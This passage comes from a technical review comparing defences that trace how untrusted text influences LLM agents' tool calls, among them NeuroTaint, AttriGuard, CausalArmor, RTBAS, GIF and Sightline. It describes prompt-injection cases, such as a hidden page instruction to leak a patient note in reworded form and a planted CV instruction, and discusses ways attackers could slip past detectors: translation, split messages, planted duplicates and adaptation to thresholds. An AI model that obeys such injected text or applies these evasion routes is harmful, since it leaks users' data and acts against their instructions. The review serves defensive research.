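| Treat every model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Taxonomy labels only | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| The same, with the labels added to its prompt | 89.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% |
| Labels first, then Claude checks the code path | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The last method used the labels to exclude 41 pairs in which the model had ignored the input, been unable to use it or refused the request. Two of these exclusions were wrong. Claude then judged whether the model's output could reach the operation in each remaining pair.

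It is uncertain how much the labels contributed to this success. Xu, Meng and colleagues did not test the final code check without the labels, and the final code check's prompt differs from the one in the third row. F1 without the labels could have been from 78% to 93% (calculated), depending on how Claude would have judged the 41 excluded pairs.

The labels also describe what happened to one harmless value. A model that ignores an ordinary file name may obey one that contains an instruction, so the reliability of a label that clears an input depends on the attacks used to test it. The relation changed in all six attacks that the study reproduced on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The model first used the injected text to generate actions, but after the developers fixed the code, it ignored the text in five cases and refused in one.

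The second application was program slicing, which collects the lines of code that can affect a chosen point in a program. Programmers use slices to find the cause of an error. An ordinary slicer includes the code behind every input to a prompt, even an input that the model ignores. The labels let the slicer leave that unneeded code out. This shortened the slices by 15% on average in the 26 files where it removed anything, and by 1.3% across all 295 files. The largest cut, in a program called BabyCommandAGI, was from 127 lines to 79.

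### A reworded sentence and a reworded query

The form of the output matters because of what happens to it next. If the agent writes "the supplier wants its money sooner" instead of "invoices fall due after 14 days", a colleague reads a vaguer sentence and can ask what it means. A database runs whatever query it receives. Suppose a user asks which invoices are unpaid and the model writes the query in SQL, the usual database language:

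```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE paid = 0
DELETE FROM invoices WHERE paid = 0
```

The first query lists the unpaid invoices, and the second deletes them. The two queries share a topic and have nearly the same wording, so an encoder may well place them close together. The usual protection against SQL injection doesn't help either, because it stops a value such as a customer's name from changing the command around it, but here the model writes the command itself. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reviews studies in which LLM agents exposed such flaws, including SQL injection, command injection and access to files outside the permitted folder.

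Xu, Meng and colleagues found the same difference. An attack could reach a dangerous operation through 20 of the 21 inputs that shaped generated code, 14 of the 88 that were paraphrased and one of the 43 that were summarised. All of these files contained a dangerous operation, so the rates are a poor guide to programs in general, but the ordering is plausible. Prose can still do harm by giving a person a false account number to pay or by passing an instruction to another model. Even so, there is good reason to make a tracker stricter when the sink executes its argument than when a person reads it.

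### When the signal fades

Cai and colleagues attribute ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses on TaintBench to repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse, which left the sink's text too far from the source. Results from other studies differ on how fast repeated rewriting moves a text away from its original. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, with instructions to keep the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and fell furthest when three different models took turns. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), the first paraphrase caused most of the drop in similarity, and for most models similarity then stayed about the same. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some chains kept drifting, while others settled into a short cycle of nearly identical texts.

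A single model that only paraphrases can thus preserve the signal for a long time. The signal will probably fade sooner in an agent's text, because the agent also summarises, combines sources and may pass the result to other models. If each version were compared with the one before it, the similarity scores would stay high, but a long enough chain of small changes could link texts that have nothing in common.

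A similarity score can also stay high when the meaning changes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase medical texts up to five times, and a growing share of the versions expressed more certainty than the original. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them. This is tolerable for tracing a flow, because a negated copy still comes from the source. But the score can't show whether the agent reported the page correctly.

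No single threshold fits all these cases. *ReGround* (2026) measured the similarity between peer reviewers' comments and the passages, figures and tables they actually referred to, and the average was only 0.377. A comment responds to a passage without restating it, much as an agent may act on a page without repeating it. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) got its best F1, 0.72, at a threshold of 0.89 when matching hypotheses extracted from papers. One wrong match scored 0.875 because both texts mentioned a "covert influence". NeuroTaint's thresholds would have accepted it, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because each study used a different encoder.

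### Answers too short to match

If the agent asks a model whether the payment terms have changed, the answer "yes" has no meaningful similarity to the page. A label would still cover the answer, but a similarity test can't connect it to the page, so NeuroTaint has to fall back on its counterfactual test.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) defines provenance in a way that does cover short answers. A passage counts as provenance if the same model, given only that passage and the question, returns an equivalent answer. For the answer "yes", the sentence about invoices might pass this test while the supplier's history fails it. But passing shows only that a passage is sufficient for the answer, and the model may have used a different one. When only two answers are possible, an irrelevant passage can also pass by chance.

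### Writing to stay below the threshold

An attacker can choose how the agent rewords a text. In one TaintBench scenario, a web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but to rewrite it "in polished analyst language instead of quoting it verbatim". NeuroTaint caught this because the rewritten note kept its meaning. An attacker who knew the thresholds could instead ask for a French version, spread the note over several messages or bury it in a long report. Cai and colleagues exclude hidden encodings from their threat model and report no tests against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

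Munirathinam did run such a test on the synonym detector. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none after the attacker had studied its synonym groups. NeuroTaint's performance can't be predicted from 20 attacks on a different kind of detector, but an attacker could study a published threshold in the same way.

How much the attacker gains depends on what the tracker does when it finds no match. NeuroTaint reports no flow unless its counterfactual test detects one. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) is stricter about arguments that carry authority. Its resolver looks first for an exact match with something the user wrote or a trusted constant, then for an exact match with a tool's output, and then for a reliable transformation of a known source. If the argument's origin is still unclear, it gets low trust, so disguising a false account number would make the payment harder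 to carry out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) likewise rejects an argument that should come from the context but has no source there, but it exempts text that the model is supposed to compose. That exemption is hard to avoid, but it leaves the body of an email, where most rewording happens, without this protection.

### Can similarity establish origin?

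Similarity has no direction, so the cosine between a page and an email is the same whichever came first. It is just as high if both repeat a third text, such as the user's request, and it may also be high if the model already knew the fact. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) found a similar problem in research that tries to reconstruct language from brain recordings. Fixed outputs produced without the recordings still got substantial scores for similarity to the correct text, because they were fluent and generic.

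A match is therefore evidence of origin only to the extent that a text from elsewhere would be unlikely to match. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the sink texts derive from the page and the test flags 90% of those. If it also flags 1% of the other texts, which are unrelated to the page, a flagged text has a 99% chance of deriving from the page. If the other texts are about the same topic and the test flags 60% of them, the chance falls to 60%. The random marker is strong evidence because its false-alarm rate is practically zero. The rate is nearly as low for a 22-character account number, but much higher for a sentence about payment terms.

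The best defense of NeuroTaint is that it never relies on similarity alone. The graph first limits the candidates to sources that the agent read before the call and that have a recorded path to it. This also gives the comparison a direction, from source to call. If only one candidate is about the subject of the email, a close match is good evidence that the email drew on it.

The restriction helps least when the agent has read several texts on the same subject, because all of them remain candidates. NeuroTaint's false alarms in the shared-topic scenarios of TaintBench occurred even though the graph had already narrowed the candidates. A comparison like the one in the brain study would at least expose the problem by scoring the email against similar pages that the agent never read and checking whether the page it did read stands out. If an agent has read ten articles and used three, even this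 may not separate the three from the other seven. One would have to remove an article and see whether the report changes.

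## Testing influence by removing the source

Comparing texts doesn't help when the source and the tool call have nothing in common, as with the supplier's page and the agent's message to the finance director, "Could you call me today?" To find out whether the page caused the message, one has to know what the agent would have done without the page.

Cai and colleagues define influence in this way. Let Π be the agent's run, *i* the step that returned the source, and *j* a later tool call. Π′ is the same run with the result of step *i* replaced by neutral text. The source influenced the call if

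tool*ⱼ* does not occur in Π′, or args*ⱼ*(Π′) ≠ args*ⱼ*(Π).

The message to the finance director meets this condition if removing the page makes the agent send no message or write to somebody else. A summary of the page would also meet it, because removing the page changes the summary. Cai and colleagues therefore use the term "implicit control influence" only if none of the source's content appears in the arguments.

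Their main example doesn't fit this restriction. An agent searches the web and normally runs code afterwards. A planted search result contains an instruction to upload everything to an outside server first, so the agent calls an upload tool instead. Cai and colleagues claim that such attacks leave no data footprint in the call. But the agent copies the server's address from the search result into the call, so the address would score 1 on NeuroTaint's text-overlap test. NeuroTaint also has a separate overlap threshold, 0.40, for implicit flows. String matching may therefore have caught some of the 37 implicit-control scenarios that NeuroTaint detected on TaintBench, and the published results don't show how many the counterfactual test caught by itself.

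The neutral text can also affect the outcome. NeuroTaint uses a placeholder such as "No relevant information found", which keeps the format of a tool result but contains no instruction. An agent that reads this may search again or ask the user for help instead of making the original call, even if the page's advice had not influenced that call.

### Asking a judge or rerunning the agent

NeuroTaint uses a judge model to predict the outcome of the run Π′ instead of carrying it out. The judge is given descriptions of the original and changed contexts and asked whether the agent would still make the same call in the changed one. It answers yes or no, with a confidence and a reason, and a "no" raises an alarm. In one example, Cai and colleagues write that NeuroTaint "re-queries the agent", but in their published prompt, the judge is only asked for a prediction.

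A prediction uses only 457 tokens per query on average and doesn't require running any tool twice. But the judge can only estimate what an agent would plausibly do. If the agent misreads the user's request and emails the wrong person, the judge may wrongly attribute the email to the page because the request doesn't explain it. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to mislead it, just as they could try to mislead the LLM that draws AgentArmor's edges.

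Siddiqui and colleagues compared asking a model which documents influenced it with measuring their influence directly, though they studied answers rather than tool calls. They gave two Llama-2 models 14 documents and asked which ones a particular answer needed. The smaller model identified the right combinations for 2% of the questions and the larger one for 13%. Removing documents and recalculating the probability of the answer identified them for 86% with either model. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the larger model did much better when it had only two documents to consider, so a current judge is probably more reliable than these models were. The low scores are still a reason to test a judge's predictions against actual reruns, and Cai and colleagues report no such test.

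### AttriGuard: rerunning with weakened tool results

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that does rerun the agent, before each tool call takes effect:

1. The agent proposes one or more calls.
2. AttriGuard rewrites the tool results so far to weaken any control they have over the agent.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, based on the user's request, its own earlier actions and the weakened results.
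4. If this shadow run contains a sufficiently similar call, the proposed call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an empty result and a warning about an injection.

Weakening the results should preserve facts the agent needs, such as the payment terms, while making any instructions in them ineffective. Removing the results completely would block the summary the user asked for, because the shadow run could not produce it.

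*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested AttriGuard independently on 24 cases. Each case paired a call that the user had authorised with a matching one that the user had not, such as a transfer to the wrong recipient. In 240 checks of each type, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference (unauthorised minus authorised) has a confidence interval of −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised calls more often.

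The shadow run explains much of this result. AttriGuard lets a call through without further review if the shadow run contains exactly the same call, which happened with 138 of the unauthorised calls but only 70 of the authorised ones. AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it did review and 66% of the authorised ones. The weakened text may still have steered the shadow run towards the attacker's call, although Ahad and colleagues stress that their data don't establish this.

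AttriGuard did better when the agent could continue after each block. On 14 tasks that included a text contradicting the user's instructions, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. In 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. But in all nine cases where it blocked an authorised call, the agent failed to achieve the user's outcome. The tested version also had a bug that let calls skip the usual check after a block that returned only empty results, and 18 of 168 privileged calls skipped it this way.

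Zhang, Xu and colleagues developed AgentSentry, a separate system from the similarly named Agent-Sentry monitor. They describe their method in the title of their 2026 paper as "temporal causal diagnostics and context purification". Ahad and colleagues cite AgentSentry among the systems that use the context to restrict how a run continues, but did not test it.

### CausalArmor: leaving out one source at a time

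Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, don't rerun the agent to detect influence. They calculate how probable its proposed call would be without each part of the context. They do this only at privileged decisions, such as sending, writing or executing something. For a call *Y*, a context *C* and a part *X* of that context, the leave-one-out attribution is

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

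CausalArmor calculates Δ for the user's request *U* and for each untrusted tool result *S*, and divides it by the number of tokens in *Y*. It flags *S* if

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ.

With the default τ = 0, CausalArmor flags a tool result that supports the call more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes it flag more results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent emails the finance director with probability 0.8, which would fall to 0.7 without the user's request and to 0.01 without the page. Then Δ(*U*) = log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13 and Δ(page) = log(0.8/0.01) = 4.4, so CausalArmor flags the page. Dividing both values by the length of the call doesn't change the comparison.

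When CausalArmor flags text, a second model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts, instead of the call being blocked immediately. CausalArmor then deletes the agent's reasoning from the steps after that text, and the agent chooses again. A false alarm therefore adds delay and may remove useful details, but the agent can still finish the task.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so CausalArmor uses a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, as a proxy. It therefore measures what would influence Gemma rather than the agent's own model. Kim and colleagues tested the substitution by checking whether the defence still stopped attacks, and found that it stopped nearly all of them when the proxy had more than 12 billion parameters. They also advise keeping the choice of proxy secret, since an attacker who knows it could optimise an attack against it.

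DoomArena is a test environment in which an attacking model reads the conversation and changes a shop's database during the run. Attacks there on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. CausalArmor reduced task completion without attacks from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer. PiGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injections, allowed 5.6% of the attacks but reduced task completion to 55.1%. CausalArmor did well against an attacker who adapts to the conversation, but these results do not show whether it would resist one who deliberately keeps each source's Δ low.

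Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point in a run of *T* steps:

*T* · *M* · exp(−(β + γ)).

*M* is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the user's action once the cleaned text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action. Both are differences in log probability. With ten steps and five malicious actions, β + γ = 8 gives a bound of 1.7%. At β + γ = 3, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that both margins are positive at every step, so it doesn't cover an attack that CausalArmor fails to flag.

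### Regenerating the answer from fewer documents

NeuroTaint, AttriGuard and CausalArmor use the estimate of influence to judge a call that the agent has already proposed. Siddiqui and colleagues instead use it to find out which documents the model could do without, and then generate the output again without them. Their method, permissive label propagation, works as follows:

1. The model produces an answer *y* from all the documents. By the join rule, *y* gets their combined label.
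2. For each less restrictive label, the algorithm keeps only the documents that this label covers and calculates how well the model predicts *y* from them.
3. If the quality falls by no more than a tolerance λ, it accepts the label and tries still less restrictive ones. Otherwise it abandons that branch.
4. The application picks one of the least restrictive labels found. The model then generates a new answer *y*′ from the documents under that label alone, and *y*′ receives the label.

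The measure of quality is negative perplexity, where *pₖ* is the probability that the model gives to the *k*-th of the *n* tokens in *y*:

*U* = −(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the text becomes less predictable. In one experiment, a search for the population of New York returned "approximately 8.4 million" from a trusted source and "around 8 million" from an untrusted one. If the perplexity of the answer "8.4 million" were 1.20 with both results and 1.35 with the trusted one alone, quality would fall by 0.15. This is less than a λ of 0.2, so with that setting the algorithm would accept the trusted label.

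Relabelling the original answer would be risky because the model had read the untrusted result when it wrote that answer. If the estimate were wrong or an attacker had manipulated it, untrusted content would pass as trusted. Regeneration prevents this because the model writes *y*′ without access to the excluded documents. A wrong estimate can make *y*′ worse but can't put excluded content into it.

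A small leak remains because the excluded documents can still determine whether the algorithm accepts a label, and therefore whether the system returns *y*′ at all. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker can add distracting text to prevent an improvement. If the documents are secret, an observer who sees the answer's label may learn something about their contents, much as in Denning's example of a branch that does not run.

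Three experiments tested the method:

- In a synthetic test with 14 documents per question and over 16,000 possible labels, it found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions.
- On pairs of news articles, a better label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The smaller Llama-2 model found it for 57% of these. In 23% of the cases where the method relaxed a label, it left out a document that the answer needed.
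- In a set of 40 agent conversations, half of which allowed a better label, it improved 17 of the 20 labels with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the models which sources mattered improved nine and 16.

The agent result is the most relevant but also the least certain. With 17 successes in 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 62% and 97%. The first two experiments scored a correct answer from the dataset, whereas a real system would have to score whatever answer the model gave. The right λ differed considerably between datasets, so it would need to be tuned for each new application.

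For the supplier's page, the method could give the room booking and the message to the finance director different labels, which a context label does not allow. The model predicts the booking equally well without the page, so the system can regenerate the booking from the user's request and label it trusted. The message stays untrusted because the model predicts it poorly without the page. When the system removes the page, it must also remove whatever the agent wrote after reading it. Siddiqui and colleagues allow for this by treating earlier model outputs as documents with their own labels.

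### Copies and joint causes

Suppose a second website repeats the supplier's advice to involve the finance department. If either page is enough to make the agent write to the finance director, the agent will still send the message when only one page is removed. Testing each page separately would therefore suggest that neither had any influence, even though the agent would not have sent the message if both had been removed.

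In the invented CausalArmor example, the probability of the email might fall from 0.80 to 0.79 if one copy is removed and to 0.01 if both are. Each copy has a Δ of 0.01, below the 0.13 for the user's request, so CausalArmor flags neither. Removing both would give a Δ of 4.4.

Two sources can also influence an action only in combination. A web page might advise emailing whoever approves invoices, while a staff directory lists the finance director as the approver. Removing either source prevents the email. Under a removal test, each source therefore counts as fully responsible, even though the directory is an ordinary, accurate list.

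The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the effect between the sources. Each source's share is the average change it makes when the sources are added one by one, across every possible order. In the next table, an effect of 1 means that the email depends completely on the source, or on the sources together.

| | Removing page A | Removing page B | Removing both | Shapley value of each |
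|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both pages are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value detects the copies but can't distinguish them from joint causes. It also requires many more tests as the number of sources grows. Kim and colleagues suggest approximating it in future work. They acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction so thinly over several sources that none exceeds the threshold, but they expect this to be hard because instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate their influence in one place. That may hold for instructions split into fragments, but complete copies are much easier to plant because the attacker only has to publish the same sentence twice.

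An agent can also copy an instruction into its own reasoning or a summary. When Kim and colleagues cleaned the flagged tool result but left the agent's later reasoning in place, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. AttriGuard's shadow run keeps the agent's earlier actions, which may also reflect an instruction that the rewritten results no longer contain.

For many policies, it's enough to know whether any untrusted text influenced the call, so one can remove or weaken all untrusted text at once. AttriGuard does this with tool results, and permissive label propagation removes every document above the chosen label, so two untrusted copies of the same text disappear together. A copy in a trusted document remains. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a useful form of endorsement, for example when an administrator confirms advice from a forum. But the advice also gains the trusted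 label if the administrator forwards the forum post without checking it.

Kim and colleagues describe MELON, a defence that reverses the test by removing the user's request. If the agent still makes the same call, the instruction probably came from somewhere else. Repeating a planted instruction doesn't prevent the test from detecting it, because every copy stays in the context.

### Noise and cost

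Agents usually choose their words, and sometimes their tools, partly at random, so a rerun without the page may differ from the original even if the page had no influence. Requiring identical arguments would flag almost every email, since the agent rarely writes the same text twice. AttriGuard's review therefore accepts similar calls.

Suppose the agent books the meeting room in 90% of runs, with or without the page. A single rerun without the page will omit the booking 10% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the page caused it. If ten sources each get one such rerun, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. More runs reduce the error, but reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 60 runs with the source and 60 without it (at a 5% significance level and 80% power). CausalArmor avoids sampling by reading the probability of the call from the proxy model. NeuroTaint's majority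 vote over five runs reduces the effect of chance on its final verdict, but it doesn't show whether the judge's predictions are right.

The number of tests depends on how each method treats the sources. For one decision after *n* sources, the extra work is roughly:

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| NeuroTaint's judge | up to *n* short queries |
| CausalArmor | *n* + 2 probability calculations in one batch, plus cleaning if it flags a source |
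| AttriGuard | one rerun, plus weakening the new tool results |
| Permissive labels, trusted or untrusted only | one probability calculation, plus regeneration if the label improves |
| Removing every possible combination | 2*ⁿ* − 1 tests |

Testing every combination of ten sources takes 1,023 tests, while testing only single sources and pairs takes 55. Removing pairs would reveal the influence of an instruction that appears in two sources, but not one that appears in three, because a copy would always remain.

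### When influence is legitimate

Even a perfect removal test would flag the summary of the supplier's page, because the summary depends on the page, as the user intended. Detecting an attack therefore requires knowing what the user authorised as well as what influenced the agent.

Ahad and colleagues illustrate this with a request to transfer money to Alice. If the user doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look it up, and the transfer depends on the result. In each of their 24 cases, they moved one such value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The call, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same. They then measured how much the user's request and the untrusted text each supported the call. They had no code for CausalArmor's score, so they used their own reconstruction of it.

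Lower scores mean more suspicious, and all 24 cases scored lower after the move, by an average of 1.18 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the authorised call with an unauthorised one lowered the score by only another 0.53 and 0.46. The score does contain information about attacks, but on average a harmless lookup changed it more than a change of recipient did. A threshold that flagged no authorised calls caught 25% of the unauthorised calls with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

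These cases isolate the problem but don't show how common it is. CausalArmor's high task completion suggests its cleaning step often preserves the facts a legitimate call needs. A system that blocked every flagged call would complete fewer tasks.

Adding a model that applies written rules to the influential text helps in some situations. AgentWatcher, a monitor of this kind, flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised calls and four of the authorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 calls, including those that did what the user had asked. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but also reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

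A separate policy for each argument, as in FIDES, is more precise. A policy that required a trusted recipient would stop a tool result from replacing Alice with somebody else. But a removal test can't help the policy detect a false account number, because the transfer depends on the number in the same way whether it is true or false. Someone still has to decide whether the tool result may supply Alice's account number.

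## Measuring influence inside the model

Removal tests need extra computation for each source, and they can miss an instruction that appears in two places. A system with access to the model's internals can look for influence in the original run instead. If the agent writes "Could you call me today?" to the finance director, the model's attention to the supplier's page, or the message's sensitivity to small changes in that page, may show that the page influenced the message. RTBAS, GIF and Sightline use such measurements to decide which labels a tool call should carry.

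### RTBAS: screening and masking

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, wanted agents to stop asking users to confirm every tool call. Before each step, their system does the following:

1. A screener picks the regions of the context that the next step depends on.
2. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions.
3. It masks every region whose label may not flow to the joined label.
4. The model proposes a tool call from what is left. If the joined label breaks the policy, the user has to confirm the call.

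For the room booking, the screener should pick only the user's request. The joined label is then trusted, RTBAS masks the supplier's page, and the booking goes ahead. For the message to the finance director, the screener should pick the page, so the label is untrusted and the user has to confirm.

If the screener wrongly decides that the message doesn't depend on the page, RTBAS masks the page, so the agent can't follow its advice. The mistake may cause the task to fail, but it doesn't give untrusted text a trusted label. Permissive label propagation has the same safeguard, since it regenerates the answer without the excluded documents.

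Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a judge model to identify which regions matter. The second has the agent draft its next message, then runs a small open model over the context and the draft. It multiplies each of the small model's attention weights by its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's prediction error depends on that weight. A small neural network then uses the results for each region to classify whether that region matters. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

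RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy when the agent used GPT-4o. It did not track one planted instruction because the instruction was in text written by the user, which was labeled as trusted. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention network. The 2% loss in the paper's abstract applies only to runs under attack. On the Slack tasks, the agents completed 22% and 33%, partly because the test skipped every flagged call instead of asking a user. GPT-4o is outdated, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

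Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 test cases about private data. Asking for confirmation every time led to unnecessary requests in 11 of them, compared with three for the judge and six for the attention network. The judge and the network each missed four cases where confirmation was needed. When that happens, RTBAS masks the private data and continues, so the usual result is a failed task rather than a leak.

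### GIF: adding noise to the source

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate how much information flows from a source instead of answering yes or no. The name stands for Geometric Information Flow. Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF considers what would happen if someone added random noise *U*, with variance σ², to the embeddings of one span of text. It then bounds the mutual information between *U* and the next token *Y*, which is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about the noise. If the output doesn't depend on the span, the mutual information is zero. The bound is

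½ log det(I + σ²M), with M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J.

Here I is the identity matrix. The other terms follow a small change from the span to the output:

- J converts a change in the span's embeddings into a change in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token.
- W converts that into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens.
- F = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ measures how much a change in the scores shifts the probabilities *p*. Statisticians call it the Fisher information.
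- Wᵀ and Jᵀ carry the result back to the span, so that *u*ᵀM*u* measures how visibly a small change *u* in the embeddings shifts the prediction.

The determinant combines the effects of changing the span in different directions. If M has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and so on, the bound equals ½ Σ log(1 + σ²λᵢ). With σ² = 1 and logarithms to base 2, a direction with λ = 3 contributes one bit and a direction with λ = 0 contributes nothing.

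In Štorek and colleagues' main example, a company's agent screens job applications. The developer's instructions require five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. The applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the developer's instructions and 16 to the remaining text. The relative sizes are more informative than the absolute numbers, which depend on the chosen σ², and they suggest that the planted instruction influenced the decision more than the hiring criteria did.

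Calculating M exactly is too slow for a whole run, so GIF estimates the sum of M's eigenvalues by sending random test vectors through the network. On 150 tokens from AgentDojo tool calls, the estimates ranked the sources in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of at least 0.957.

### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues proved that the bound is locally sound:

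*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ log det(I + σ²M) + *o*(σ²) as σ² approaches 0.

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than σ². The exact mutual information compares the model's prediction under each noise sample with its average prediction over all samples, which is impractical to compute. The proof replaces this average with the prediction without noise, which can only increase the result. For a small change *u*, the difference between the predictions with and without the change is approximately ½*u*ᵀM*u*. Averaged over the noise, this gives σ²/2 times the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the bound differs from this by a term of order σ⁴. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean.

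The theorem covers one prompt, one output token and very small changes to the embeddings. Replacing the supplier's page with a different page is a large change, so the theorem doesn't bound its effect.

In one of Štorek and colleagues' cases, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that named a neighbour but left out the neighbour's address. GIF assigned the address zero flow, while attention in the last layer gave it 9%. Štorek and colleagues describe this as certifying zero flow. But if the model left the address out because it classified the address as private, then the address did affect the comment, even though small changes to its embedding had no effect.

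### GIF on three benchmarks

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on AgentDojo and MSB, which contain prompt injections, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web-browsing agents disclose private data. The agents ran on six open models. The first test used no declassifier, which in this work means a model that makes the final decision to allow or deny a call. For each tool call, they calculated what share of the context tokens GIF ranked highest belonged to the planted instruction or the private data, whose positions they knew. They then checked whether this share was higher in runs with a violation than in runs without one.

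The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a random run with a violation scores higher than a random run without one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The simple gradient measures only how much a token affects the score of the output token the model chose.

| Method and number of tokens | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF, top 5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Simple gradient, top 5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
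| RTBAS, top 5 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GIF, top 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Simple gradient, top 50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS, top 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly outperforms Štorek and colleagues' reimplementation of RTBAS but hardly improves on the simple gradient. The information-theoretic formula therefore adds little to the ranking in most of these tests.

The paper's abstract and the group's project page, DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), both claim "near-perfect recall rates even without a downstream declassifier". The published tables for this test give AUROC and a related measure, but not recall at a fixed threshold. Recall alone would also prove little, since a detector that flags every run has perfect recall. An AUROC of 0.75 on AgentDAM means the detector puts a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

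In the second test, a declassifier saw only the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three spans with the highest GIF scores. Its detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the whole run. The shorter input used 59–73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB, but only about a fifth fewer on AgentDAM, where runs contain less irrelevant history. With three spans, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 reading the whole run on AgentDojo and MSB, at less than an eightieth of the cost. This is good evidence that GIF can find the text a reviewer should see, though the reviewer still has to judge whether the influence is harmful.

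### Sightline: learning which reads are uses

Xu and colleagues designed Sightline to decide which labels a system can drop. They call each value that a program inserts into a prompt an input, and ask whether it reached the output. An input reaches the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content or if that content determined a decision, a selection or the format.

A model often attends to inputs that it doesn't use, so Sightline learns from labelled examples to tell when an input was used. It runs a model once over the recorded prompt and output. For every attention head, it measures the average attention from the output to the input, the highest such attention at any one position, and the share of the head's attention to the prompt that goes to the input. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input, which a logistic regression combines into a score.

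The regression can give a head a negative weight, so more attention from that head counts as evidence that the model did not use the input. This makes sense when one head cancels what another has written. Disallowing negative weights reduced AUROC on the development data from 0.965 to about 0.92. Averaging the heads within each layer lost even more information.

Three LLMs from different companies produced the reference labels. They read each prompt and output, discussed their disagreements and decided by majority. On a sample of 200 pairs, two of the researchers agreed with the LLMs fairly well (κ = 0.74 across all five raters). Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on one collection of open-source programs and tested it on 4,918 pairs per model from 2,103 other repository families, each made up of a repository and its copies. The programs' prompts were real, but an LLM invented plausible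 values for their inputs.

About seven in eight inputs reach the output, so a method that reports every input as reaching it would have high accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore use Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for inputs that reach the output and the F1 for those that don't. Reporting every input scores about 47 out of 100, while Sightline scores from 81.1 to 86.7 on the four models.

The LLM labels may be wrong, so Xu and colleagues also planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in prompts. Sightline reported the flow in all 476 cases where the value appeared word for word in the output. However, copied text is easy to detect, and a string matcher would also find it.

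### Setting the threshold

A system that drops labels needs to know how often it will drop one that matters. Sightline uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores of past examples into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The flows in one program tend to resemble each other, so Xu and colleagues treat each repository family as a unit:

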